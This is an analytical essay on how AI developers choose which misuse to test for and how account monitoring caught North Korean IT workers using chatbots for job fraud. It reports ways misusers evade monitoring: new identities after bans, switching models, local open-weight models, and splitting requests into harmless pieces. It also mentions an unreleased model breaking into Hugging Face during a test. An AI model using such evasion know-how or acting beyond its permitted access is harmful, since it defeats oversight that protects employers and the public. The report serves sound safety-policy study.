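But finding this combination didn't require searching through all 1,000. The FBI had put its name to two public warnings about remote programming jobs within six weeks of each other, one about North Koreans and the other about AI. If OpenAI had asked an investigator who knew of both warnings which criminals would most want help getting and keeping a programming job, North Korea would probably have been among the first answers.

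## How do developers choose which misuse to test for, and how does this case fare?

Developers choose mainly by how bad the worst outcome could be. Before releasing a model, OpenAI and Anthropic look hardest for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as an epidemic started with an engineered virus. They leave smaller harms, including most fraud, to usage rules and account monitoring. The IT worker scheme falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. It would be hard to test for even if it were much larger, because the workers use AI for ordinary programming and writing.

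### The written rules

OpenAI tracks three areas of ability most closely under its *Preparedness Framework* (last updated 15 April 2025): biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). It keeps a threat model for each area and sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, also needs them during development. OpenAI also studies five other areas that it doesn't yet track as closely, including nuclear and radiological weapons.

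OpenAI adds an area to its main list if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

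OpenAI adopted these criteria between its two case studies on the workers. When it published the first, in February 2025, it was still using its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it had written to deal with "catastrophic risks". OpenAI tracked persuasion under that version but stopped doing so in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline saying that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

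Job fraud might have fitted under persuasion, since the workers have to convince an interviewer of a false life story. But OpenAI's explanation of the change was mostly about political views and influence operations. The company left these to its usage rules and to investigations of misuse, and linked to its February 2025 report on malicious uses of its models as an example of such investigations. It had published its first case study on the workers that same month, so it already knew about them when it adopted criteria that leave them out.

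Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and deals with catastrophic risk. Anthropic defines this without a dollar threshold, as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons and AI. Anthropic writes that other harms also matter, but it addresses them through its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

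Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and still applied when the company published its case study on the workers in August (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.0 still concerns catastrophes, so neither the old policy nor the new one would have led Anthropic to test for job fraud.

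OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. That is still a large disaster, but the financial threshold is hundreds of times lower than in the Preparedness Framework.

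OpenAI applies the lower bar to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its examples of manipulation are election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. The document mentions extortion and theft under loss of control, as things a model might do by itself. The IT workers have committed both, using the model as an aid at most.

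METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from an organisation that tests AI models, suggests how other developers might apply the European code, and is based mainly on the code's safety chapter. A developer following the sample would identify risks, analyse them, and then decide which it can accept. METR wrote the sample for "potential catastrophic risks", so a developer that copied it would probably leave out job fraud when identifying risks.

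OpenAI has since announced changes to its own framework, for reasons unrelated to fraud. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had also found that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) describes a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI uses milder language in its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. There it promises to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, security and work on the models' behaviour, both in training and after release.

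The April 2025 criteria still seem to be the latest. OpenAI used the existing framework in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) to declare Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, mentions a framework in preparation, but for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes safeguards from research to release. OpenAI appears not to have published new selection criteria by then.

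### The case against OpenAI's five criteria

The scheme clearly satisfies at most one of the criteria, and OpenAI requires all five.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does the scheme meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to a severe harm | Yes for fraud; for severe harm, only by way of weapons |
| Measurable | Tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Hardly |
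| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | No, unless weapons count |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with tools from about 2021 | Mostly no |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Mostly no |

Investigators have watched suspected workers use chatbots for job fraud, so the path from one to the other is not hypothetical. But OpenAI asks for a path to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. Unpaid taxes, wasted salaries and stolen source code don't cause harm on that scale, and only the weapons that the wages help pay for could.

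A developer can easily measure the relevant abilities by scoring a model on website repairs or answers to interview questions, but the scores would mostly reflect how useful the model is to any programmer. The scheme's earnings also depend on facilitators, bank accounts and how carefully employers check their staff, none of which a test of the model covers.

A more demanding test could come closer by asking beginners to do a month of a web developer's work, some with the model and some without it. OpenAI makes a similar comparison for biological and chemical weapons, where it sets its High threshold at meaningful help for novices compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The test would be a fair check of Anthropic's claim that untrained people can now hold engineering jobs. It would measure how much the model helps an individual worker, but it still couldn't show how many jobs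 North Korea would gain.

The scheme falls furthest short on severity. "Hundreds of billions" must mean at least $200 billion, and the scheme's estimated revenue for 2024 was $350 million to $800 million. At those rates, it would take between 250 and just over 570 years to bring in $200 billion.

The damage can differ from the revenue, though. In the Tennessee case, employers paid more than $250,000 in wages and then spent more than $500,000 on checks and repairs. If that were typical, and if the wages counted as a loss, the damage would be about three times the revenue, or up to $2.4 billion a year. The scheme would then take a little over 80 years to reach $200 billion. But many employers received working software in return for the wages, which lowers the damage, and only the damage a model added can be attributed to it.

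The scheme comes much closer to the $1 billion bar in OpenAI's second framework, with revenue of $800 million in a year. However, that revenue comes from many separate jobs, and the $1 billion has to come from one incident. The Munchables theft, at about $62.5 million, was a sixteenth of the required size, and the thieves returned the money.

The answer also depends on how broadly OpenAI defines the category. OpenAI applies its criteria to areas of ability. An area such as cybersecurity includes every hacker in the world, while North Korean job fraud is a single operation. If OpenAI treated all AI-assisted fraud as one area, the losses would be far larger and might conceivably reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

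Whether the scheme is "net new" depends on how one describes the outcome. OpenAI asks whether somebody could have achieved the same thing without advanced AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". North Korea earning wages from remote jobs is not new, since it was doing so well before 2021, possibly with as many workers as it had in 2025. But a person who can't program holding a salaried engineering job would be new, if Anthropic is right that this happens.

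Cost is the least precise part of the definition. If a chatbot halves what a team spends on writing its applications, the outcome is new "for that cost", but so is almost everything else people do with a chatbot. OpenAI can hardly mean that every saving counts, so somebody has to judge how large a saving must be.

OpenAI does worry about AI expanding an existing crime, since it rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anthropic made nearly the same claim about the IT workers when it wrote that models had effectively removed the limit imposed by the need to train workers. If OpenAI had a threshold for fraud worded the same way, Anthropic's claim would have been enough to suggest that models had crossed it, although the evidence for the claim is weak.

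One reason to insist on new harms is that developers who prepared only for misuse they had already seen would be too late for the first engineered epidemic. OpenAI considers experience with released models an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that some new risks may need strong safeguards before the harm has ever occurred. However, insisting on new harms tends to exclude crimes that worked without AI and that AI makes cheaper, which fairly describes the IT worker scheme.

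The last criterion is whether the harm is immediate or irreversible. Wages build up over months, and an employer can stop paying as soon as it finds out. Authorities have also seized some of the money. Money that has already reached North Korea can't be recovered, but any one employer can usually survive its loss.

Critics have objected to the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that OpenAI only prepares for specific, named dangers that pass every part of the test. In the version on the forum LessWrong, the blogger says this requirement was the only technical ground they could find for dropping persuasion, and traces it to Meta. OpenAI confirms that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. The blogger fears that developers will put off dealing with slower dangers until it is too late.

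That worry is reasonable for persuasion, where harm could build up across a whole society before anybody could prove it. It doesn't help the IT worker case much, because the scheme would still fail on severity, and probably on newness, if OpenAI removed the criterion.

### An ordinary ability in the wrong hands

If OpenAI lowered its bar to $100 million a year and put job fraud on the list, its testers would have to decide what to measure. They could ask the model to repair a payment page, write a résumé and answer a recruiter's questions. Any good model would do these tasks well, so the testers would learn only that the model was generally capable.

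The fraud lies in the user's identity, which the work doesn't reveal. This is why many people argue that safety depends on more than the model. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked for it, what they do with it and who might stop them. A test that examines only the model gives the same score whether the user is an honest employee or a fraudulent one.

If testers find that a model can write convincing résumés, the developer could train it to refuse, but then it would also refuse nearly every honest job-seeker. The North Korean workers would lose a convenience, and could go back to their templates or use another company's model.

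Testing a model can, however, reveal some dangerous abilities. OpenAI tests whether a model can help with five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release, including laboratory troubleshooting. Few honest users need that help, and one malicious user who gets it could kill a great many people. If the model does well on the test, the developer can block such requests with little effect on other users.

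Who the user is still matters in biology. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block answers about biological weapons, presumably because people who work on vaccines or defences may need those answers. OpenAI also lists access for trusted users among its possible safeguards. But both companies can tell from testing a model alone that the filters are necessary, without knowing who will use it.

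A test is worth running if its result could change what the developer does. A high score on pathogens gives the developer a reason to add filters, whereas skill at building payment pages is something to advertise to programmers. The argument that safety depends on the user is therefore strong for abilities that almost everyone uses, but much weaker for those that hardly anyone needs and that could kill thousands.

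OpenAI already applies this reasoning to harmful manipulation, writing in its document for regulators that many of the risks are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing before it. Monitoring suits job fraud at least as well, because a single false résumé looks like any other résumé until somebody connects it with the account's other activity.

Testers could still check how a model responds when a user reveals the fraud, for instance by asking for help finding Americans to host company laptops for a foreign worker. That would test the model's judgement more than its skill. It would cover careless users but not those who split the request into harmless pieces.

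### The defence of concentrating on catastrophes

Developers have little time for testing. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was able to release better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It can automate many tests, but confirming a worrying result may take outside experts or a laboratory study. People who spend a month building a good test for job fraud can't use that time to find out whether the model helps novices make a virus.

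Developers also have time to recover from mistakes about fraud. If workers start using a new model in spring, the developer can ban them in summer, and employers can tighten their checks by autumn. An engineered epidemic might kill millions before anyone learned from it, and OpenAI notes that society has few safeguards against one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the five criteria as a way to identify the abilities a developer must prepare for in advance. Fraud rarely qualifies because developers can still prepare for it late, though the delay does harm.

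Other institutions already deal with fraud, and they can find out things that a model's developer can't. An employer can meet an applicant in person, a bank can see where the salary goes, and the FBI can search a laptop farm. The developer is better placed to find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, because it can examine the model before anyone outside has access to it. It would make sense for each of them to look for what it can see best.

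The events of 2026 strengthen this defence. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, it had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity was one of the three areas OpenAI tracked most closely. Having missed a danger there, the company has good reason to assign more people to cybersecurity before it starts tracking job fraud. Safeguards against such dangers also take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it covers.

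The division of labour works only while the other institutions' checks work. Chapman's laptop farm served workers at 309 companies, so those checks were already poor, and language models have since made clumsy English a less useful warning sign. A developer is well placed to warn employers when its new model makes one of their checks ineffective, but it has to notice the problem first.

### What frequent harms add up to

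The case for testing for moderate harms is that they happen often and affect many people. Expected loss, which is each loss multiplied by its probability, gives a rough way to compare them with catastrophes. The figures in the following comparison are invented.

Suppose a model makes possible a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion, and is also certain to add $200 million a year to losses from job fraud.

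| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss from the catastrophe | Expected loss from the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $200 million |
| 1 in 2,500 | $200 million | $200 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | $10 million | $200 million |

The catastrophe is 25 times as important as the fraud if its chance is 1 in 100, but the fraud is 20 times as important as the catastrophe if that chance is 1 in 50,000. People who believe the first figure will find it irresponsible to spend time on the fraud, while those who believe the second will think developers are neglecting real victims for the sake of imagined ones. Investigators can count the fraud's laptops and wages, but nobody has comparable records of AI-made catastrophes, so experts could disagree about the chance by a factor of 500 and neither side could prove the other wrong.

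Job fraud is also only one of many moderate harms. If a model added $200 million a year to each of 20 kinds of crime, the total would be $4 billion, and the catastrophe would need a yearly chance of 1 in 125 to match it. Each of the 20 would fail OpenAI's severity test if assessed separately. I think this is the best argument against a very high bar.

A developer choosing what to test needs to know how much harm each test would prevent, which these totals don't show. Suppose it has already tested so thoroughly for catastrophes that another month would cut the chance of one by only a hundredth of its current level. A first month of testing for fraud would prevent a tenth of the fraud, or $20 million a year. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, the extra month on catastrophes prevents an expected $50 million in harm and is still the better choice. If the chance is 1 in 2,500, it prevents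 an expected $2 million, and the developer should spend the month on fraud.

But a tenth is probably too high for this kind of fraud. The workers' requests look like everybody else's, so a test before release may give the developer very little to act on. If a month of testing prevented a thousandth of the fraud, it would save $200,000 a year. Spending the month on catastrophes would then be better at any chance above 1 in 25,000. Because the requests look ordinary, the case for testing in advance is weaker even for a developer who cares a great deal about fraud.

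Changing the size of the catastrophe has a similar effect. With a loss of $50 trillion, it would match the $200 million of fraud at a yearly chance of only 1 in 250,000. If the catastrophe could end civilisation, its expected loss would exceed that of fraud at almost any probability, and the calculation would be little help. A developer that took it literally would never work on anything but such catastrophes, and it would have to trust its estimate of a very small probability, which is the number in the calculation it knows least about.

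The comparison only partly resolves the dispute. Testing for catastrophes deserves most of the effort if their probability is anywhere near 1 in 100, and perhaps even if it is well below that. But it may not deserve all of the effort, because each additional month spent testing for the same danger is likely to find less. Even where there is a strong case for paying attention to moderate harms, testing before release may not be the best way to address them.

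### Should money for weapons count?

Unlike ordinary fraudsters, most of the workers answer to agencies that build North Korea's weapons. A nuclear attack on a city would far exceed OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If an AI model helps a worker earn money that helps build a nuclear weapon, one could argue that the threat model ends in severe harm.

Taken literally, OpenAI's criterion might allow this, because it asks for a plausible threat model and sets no limit on the number of steps. But the argument holds only if the wages reach the state, the state spends them on weapons it would not otherwise have built, and those weapons make an attack more likely or more deadly. Money is interchangeable, so if the workers earned less, North Korea might keep funding its weapons and cut something else. It also has other income, including thefts that Gerut put at $2 billion in one year.

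Invented figures again show how much the estimate depends on the steps. Suppose North Korea has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carrying out a nuclear attack that kills a million people. If the scheme's money raises that chance by 1 per cent, expected deaths rise by ten a year. If language models bring in a fifth of the money, their share is two deaths a year, which would be a serious harm from an assistant that builds websites. If the money raises the chance by only 0.01 per cent, their share is one death every 50 years. Nobody knows which of the two percentages is closer to the truth.

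Developers have considered states that build weapons, but as users seeking scientific help. Anthropic's March 2025 policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI likewise discusses nuclear risk in terms of classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment. A North Korean programmer who fixes a shopping site asks for none of these, but his pay may help the state buy some of them.

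If the money counted in full toward weapons risk, the category would also be hard to limit. A model would count as a weapons risk if it translated invoices for a North Korean coal exporter or helped a North Korean restaurant abroad write its menu, so testers would be back to measuring translation and arithmetic.

Because the proceeds help fund weapons, there is still good reason to treat this fraud as worse than another of the same size. An extra $10 million does more harm if it goes to a missile programme than if it goes to an ordinary criminal, even if only part of it buys missiles. A developer can use that difference to decide which suspicious accounts its investigators should look at first. The difference doesn't help when testing an unreleased model, because the model will write the same code for a North Korean worker as for any other fraudster.

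## How was the misuse found, and what can account monitoring catch?

Developers have published little about how they found the workers' accounts, but outside information clearly played a large part. Anthropic first found Claude accounts through public reporting on the scheme, then found more by privately exchanging intelligence with partners. It doesn't name the reports or partners, or say how many accounts it found through each.

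OpenAI suspected a North Korean link in February 2025 because the accounts' behaviour matched what Microsoft and Google had described, but this does not explain how it first noticed the accounts. The case study appeared in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which links to a Microsoft post from November 2024, a Google post on the misuse of generative AI, and the Florida indictment. OpenAI may have used these to search for accounts, or only to make sense of accounts it already found suspicious.

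For *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), researchers at the login company Okta also began with people whom American authorities and trusted third parties had identified as North Korean agents, and looked at the online services those people used.

Investigations that start from known workers are more likely to find accounts that belong to the scheme, but they mostly find people who resemble those already exposed. A worker who shares no server, email address or habit with an exposed team may never be found, so the case studies may describe the more careless workers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an estimate of how many workers it misses this way.

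### When monitoring works without a tip

Anthropic has found other kinds of misuse by itself. It discovered the Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, an automated tool that analyses how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Its investigators also searched for suspicious activity and found a Chinese hacker attacking Vietnamese organisations.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains a clearer example. In May 2026, a filter for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research concerned changes to how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic investigated the request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

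Few honest users ask for disguised malware or a more transmissible virus, so a single request for either can justify an investigation. The IT workers mostly asked for ordinary website code, so a filter that blocked their requests would also block legitimate web developers.

A very large fraud can be hard to detect from individual conversations. The only case in the scams and fraud section of Anthropic's September 2026 report doesn't involve IT workers. It describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write as fake users on them. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, which had exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Anthropic often catches accounts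 like these through the proxy networks they connect from, without relying on the content of their requests.

The workers may still be using Claude, even though that section has no IT worker case. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it had already described this scheme.

Anthropic's statistics on hacking don't help either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 banned accounts linked to malicious cyber activity. Anthropic selected these accounts because it knew enough about each one to match its activity to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. A worker who only repairs websites would do little that appears in that catalogue.

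### Signals that connect accounts

Single requests reveal little, so investigators look for connections. In October, OpenAI (2025) described its approach as focusing on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

The most direct connection is shared infrastructure, such as a server, an internet address or a batch of email accounts. If investigators know a North Korean team controls a server, they have good reason to examine any account that connects from it. Other technical signs are weaker. The users in OpenAI's February case hid their locations with VPNs, controlled computers remotely and used internet phone numbers, most of which appeared American. Many honest remote workers do all three, and thousands of unrelated people can share one VPN server.

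A hidden location is also poor evidence of this scheme. Most of the workers abroad live in China or Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and many other people in those countries disguise their locations too. In one campaign, people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic can still ban an account in either country without proving a link to North Korea.

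Investigators can also connect accounts through reused personas and photographs. Microsoft found workers using the same persona for several job applications and platforms. A model's developer might similarly notice two accounts with the same invented career. OpenAI reports that linking accounts and behaviour has sometimes shown that seemingly separate operations were connected.

A combination of requests can also point to fraud, especially when one person handles several stages of it. In June 2025 OpenAI observed that the suspected workers had probably used AI in every step to save time, and that this had also increased their exposure.

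Monitoring is therefore better at catching the people who run a team than a programmer who already has a job. A manager who handles many personas gives investigators many details to connect, while a worker who keeps one account for one job and asks only about its code gives them almost none. Most of the Claude use that Anthropic examined was of this second kind, which is the hardest to recognise.

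### Why an accurate detector is mostly wrong

Even a very good detector makes many mistakes when used to find a small group among millions of accounts. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, and 5,000 of them belong to the scheme. Its detector catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. All figures in this example are invented.

| | In the scheme | Not in the scheme | Total |
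|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,950 | 99,950 | 104,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,895,050 | 9,895,100 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 5 per cent of the accounts the detector flags belong to the scheme. Other users outnumber the workers by almost 2,000 to one, so wrongly flagging 1 per cent of them produces about 20 false flags for every correct one. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 of the other users.

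A single ordinary request is far weaker evidence. Suppose 90 per cent of the scheme's accounts ask for help with website code, as do 18 per cent of all other accounts. Such a request then raises the chance that an account belongs to the scheme from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 400.

An outside tip helps by narrowing the search. Suppose a partner passes on a list of 1,000 accounts that have connected from suspicious servers, and 300 of them belong to the scheme. The same detector would flag 297 of the 300 and only seven of the other 700, so almost 98 per cent of its flags would be right. The flags would be this reliable because nearly a third of the listed accounts belong to the scheme, not because the detector has improved.

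Without a tip, the developer could require a second sign before it acts, such as applications under several names. If 60 per cent of correctly flagged accounts and one in 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts show this sign, the developer would ban 2,970 accounts in the scheme and only about 100 others, but it would miss about two-fifths of the accounts in the scheme.

That result depends on the second sign being rare among the honest accounts the detector has flagged. If the detector tends to flag people who run résumé-writing services, many of them will also write under several names. If one in 20 of the wrongly flagged accounts showed the second sign, the developer would ban about 5,000 honest users, more than the number of workers it caught.

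The developer could also have people review every flag. Reviewing 104,900 accounts at 15 minutes each would take about 26,000 hours, or roughly 15 people working for a year. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would have to read the conversations of almost 100,000 people who had nothing to do with the scheme. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the flags on those people, nearly 5,000 of them would still lose their accounts.

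### Honest developers who write English as a second language

The detector would be more likely to wrongly flag honest programmers with foreign clients than other honest users. Like the IT workers, many of these programmers ask for help with English emails and unfamiliar workplace customs, often through a VPN and at odd hours because of the time difference.

Suppose 300,000 of the honest accounts belong to such programmers and the detector flags one in five of them. These programmers would make up 3 per cent of honest users but receive 60,000 wrong flags, 60 per cent of the total. Everyone else would have about a 1 in 240 chance of a wrong flag. The detector's overall error rate would still be 1 per cent, so a developer that checked only the average would not notice the problem.

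A wrongly banned programmer may lose a tool in the middle of a job, and has no easy way to prove that he isn't working for North Korea. The harm is greater if the AI developer reports flagged accounts to hiring platforms before anyone has reviewed them, because the programmer may then lose work too. Developers can reduce these mistakes by ignoring weak English and relying on behaviour that is rare among honest users, such as inventing referees for job applications.

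Anthropic can now require an identity check when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This is gentler than an immediate ban, but some of the North Korean IT workers may pass because they specialise in stolen and borrowed identities. The check also fails honest freelancers who lack acceptable papers.

### Bans and shared information

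OpenAI banned dozens of accounts in the first case and an unstated number in the second. It shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and improved its tools for comparing activity on Claude with known indicators, which are traces, such as server addresses, that identify a group.

The workers' personas depend on email accounts. Microsoft suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that it attributed to the workers, and by March 2026 it had disrupted thousands of accounts linked to the fraud. A worker who loses an established address may lose contact with recruiters, but he can open another, so lists of known addresses go out of date. Jeremy Dallman of Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the group constantly changes its profiles across many email accounts.

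AI companies can both receive evidence of misuse from other companies and share their own. OpenAI banned a group of accounts possibly connected with a Cambodian scam after a lead from Meta. In a separate case, OpenAI found possible North Korean hackers using ChatGPT to debug code that contained previously unknown addresses for downloading their programs. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies now reliably detect the programs. OpenAI could see the code before the hackers' targets did, and the security companies could then protect people who had never used ChatGPT.

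Anthropic's automatic block of Contagious Interview, the operation that sends malicious code to job-seekers, shows how much known addresses can help account monitoring detect misuse. On 22 October 2024, someone in the operation created four Claude accounts using internet addresses and domains that appear in reports by Google and the security company Silent Push. Anthropic's system immediately banned two, and the user abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

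The block worked because investigators could recognise the infrastructure the user connected through, so it would not have stopped someone using new infrastructure. The campaign continued after the block. According to outside research that Anthropic cites, the hackers went on to develop new malicious programs and compromise more than 140 victims. Anthropic suggests that the block may have kept them from improving the campaign with Claude, but it can't tell whether they used another model.

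### Did the banned workers come back?

Nobody has publicly traced a banned IT worker to a new account, but bans clearly haven't kept all suspected workers away from chatbots. Four months after its first case study, OpenAI reported similar activity, though it didn't identify the users as the same people. In 2026, the three developers at Eldritch and García's fake company still relied on ChatGPT, but OpenAI may never have banned them before.

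CrowdStrike reported that activity doubled in 2025. This suggests that the bans that year didn't end the operation, but it can't show how much the operation would have grown without them.

Other banned users have returned quickly. After Anthropic removed the accounts connected with the biology platform, the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform to use more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse. North Korean teams already create identities as part of their work, so they should easily be able to open new accounts.

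A worker who loses access to one model could also easily switch to another and paste in the same question. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post's *How North Korea's unstoppable hackers are weaponising AI* reported experts' warnings that North Korean hackers were using ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek for fraud.

The surest way to avoid account monitoring is to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on one's own computer. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, was doing this with programs such as Ollama and GPT4All (The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools*). Genians noted that this reduces the risk of exposure because the conversations stay off outside services. According to Paubox, which sells email security, the tools Kimsuky had collected revealed more than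 anything the group had deployed so far.

Kimsuky's choice doesn't show that the IT workers, a different group, have done the same. They have less to hide in each request, and commercial chatbots are convenient. But if bans became a serious nuisance, an open-weight model could probably handle their emails and much of their routine website work, and no developer would see the prompts.

A hired worker may not need a personal account, because many employers provide an AI coding assistant. His requests would then come from the employer's account, along with those of his honest colleagues.

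### What employers and hiring platforms can see

Employers and hiring platforms have evidence that a model's developer lacks:

| Evidence | Model's developer | Employer | Hiring platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts of several personas' résumés | Yes, if it can link the accounts | No | Only the finished versions |
| One photo or phone number on many applications | Sometimes | Among its own applicants | Yes |
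| The applicant's face and voice | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Where the laptop goes | Only if the user mentions it | Yes | No |
| Where the worker logs in from | Only for the chatbot | Yes | Only for the platform |
| Who receives the pay | No | Yes | Often, for freelance work |

A 2026 Microsoft post gives an example from Workday, software that companies use for hiring and staff records. Several applicant accounts viewed and submitted applications in the same repeating pattern, from infrastructure that Microsoft had already associated with the workers. Honest applicants also view and submit applications, but Microsoft considered the repetition across accounts unusual.

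Microsoft saw new hires set up payroll details from the same known infrastructure, and it saw a rise in "impossible travel" alerts during new employees' first months. Software raises this alert when one person appears to log in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. An honest employee can trigger one by switching on a VPN, so an alert calls for questions before any dismissal.

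Microsoft's security staff also warn customers directly. Microsoft says it has sent more than 200 notifications, protected more than 40 organisations, and issued its warnings within half an hour of the first detection. These figures come from a company promoting its own service, and a notification isn't a confirmed case of fraud.

Employers can make some useful checks without special software. Microsoft advises them to check that a candidate's professional and social media accounts belong to only one person, verify contact details, compare résumés for inconsistencies and hold video calls. It recommends particular care with candidates from staffing agencies, because employers may assume the agency has already checked them. An interview alone is not enough, because the person interviewed may be a stand-in for the one who will do the work.

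Employers also have a much smaller group to search. Suppose 500 people apply for a remote programming job and five of them belong to the scheme. The detector from the earlier example would flag about five scheme members and five honest applicants, so half of its flags would be right, compared with fewer than one in 20 among the developer's 10 million accounts. The employer can then invite all ten to a second, in-person interview, which takes an honest applicant an afternoon.

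## Could assessors choose scenarios that would catch cases like this?

Assessors could probably catch cases like this by starting from illegal businesses that already exist and asking what those businesses are short of. By the end of 2022, an assessor could have predicted from public documents that North Korean workers would use a language model to write applications, answer clients and produce code. The assessor would have found it much harder to tell that this prediction deserved more attention than the many others the same method would have produced.

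### Three places to start

Many assessors start by asking what is the worst thing a model could help someone do, then test whether it can. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks mostly work this way, so they leave out ordinary skills such as repairing a payment page.

Assessors can also start from the people who already make money illegally, and ask what limits them and whether a model would ease that limit. OpenAI tried a version of this in the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which considers possible misuses, the groups behind them and those groups' incentives. It points out that many harmful activities depend on people who can write well, and that a good enough model could lower this barrier. The researchers watched forums where people discussed malware and computer fraud, and asked professional analysts about state-backed hackers. They found little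 sign that either group was using language models successfully.

The IT workers faced the writing barrier, but the researchers were looking for other people. The workers serve a state and mostly do ordinary paid work, so someone watching criminal forums and hacking groups could easily miss them. The researchers also expected unreliable output to limit misuse. A disinformation bot that writes nonsense 1 per cent of the time still needs a person to check it, which limits how far the operation can grow. But an IT worker reads each answer before sending it anyway, so a less reliable model is already useful to him.

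The remaining option is to start from recorded incidents and test for the kinds of misuse that occur most often or do the most damage. This bases scenarios on what people have actually done, but it covers only misuse that somebody noticed and reported.

### What the incident records contain

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 191 cases that appeared in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, found the cases through keyword searches and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, then sorted them by people's tactics and goals. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited the system's capabilities rather than attacking the system itself. Most of the misuse took little technical skill.

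Both findings fit the IT workers well. But an assessor who had chosen tests from the study's counts would have prepared for a different kind of fraud, most obviously a fake phone call from the boss. Marchal and colleagues attribute about 18 per cent of the misuse to scams and fraud, where they recorded 45 uses of a tactic. Of these, 22 involved impersonating a real person, which across the study was mostly done with cloned voices or fake video. Only four involved invented personas, and one involved falsified evidence or documents.

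Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the media prefer sensational cases and that covert misuse may go unreported. A programmer who asks a chatbot to improve his emails is unlikely to make the news, even if he works for North Korea.

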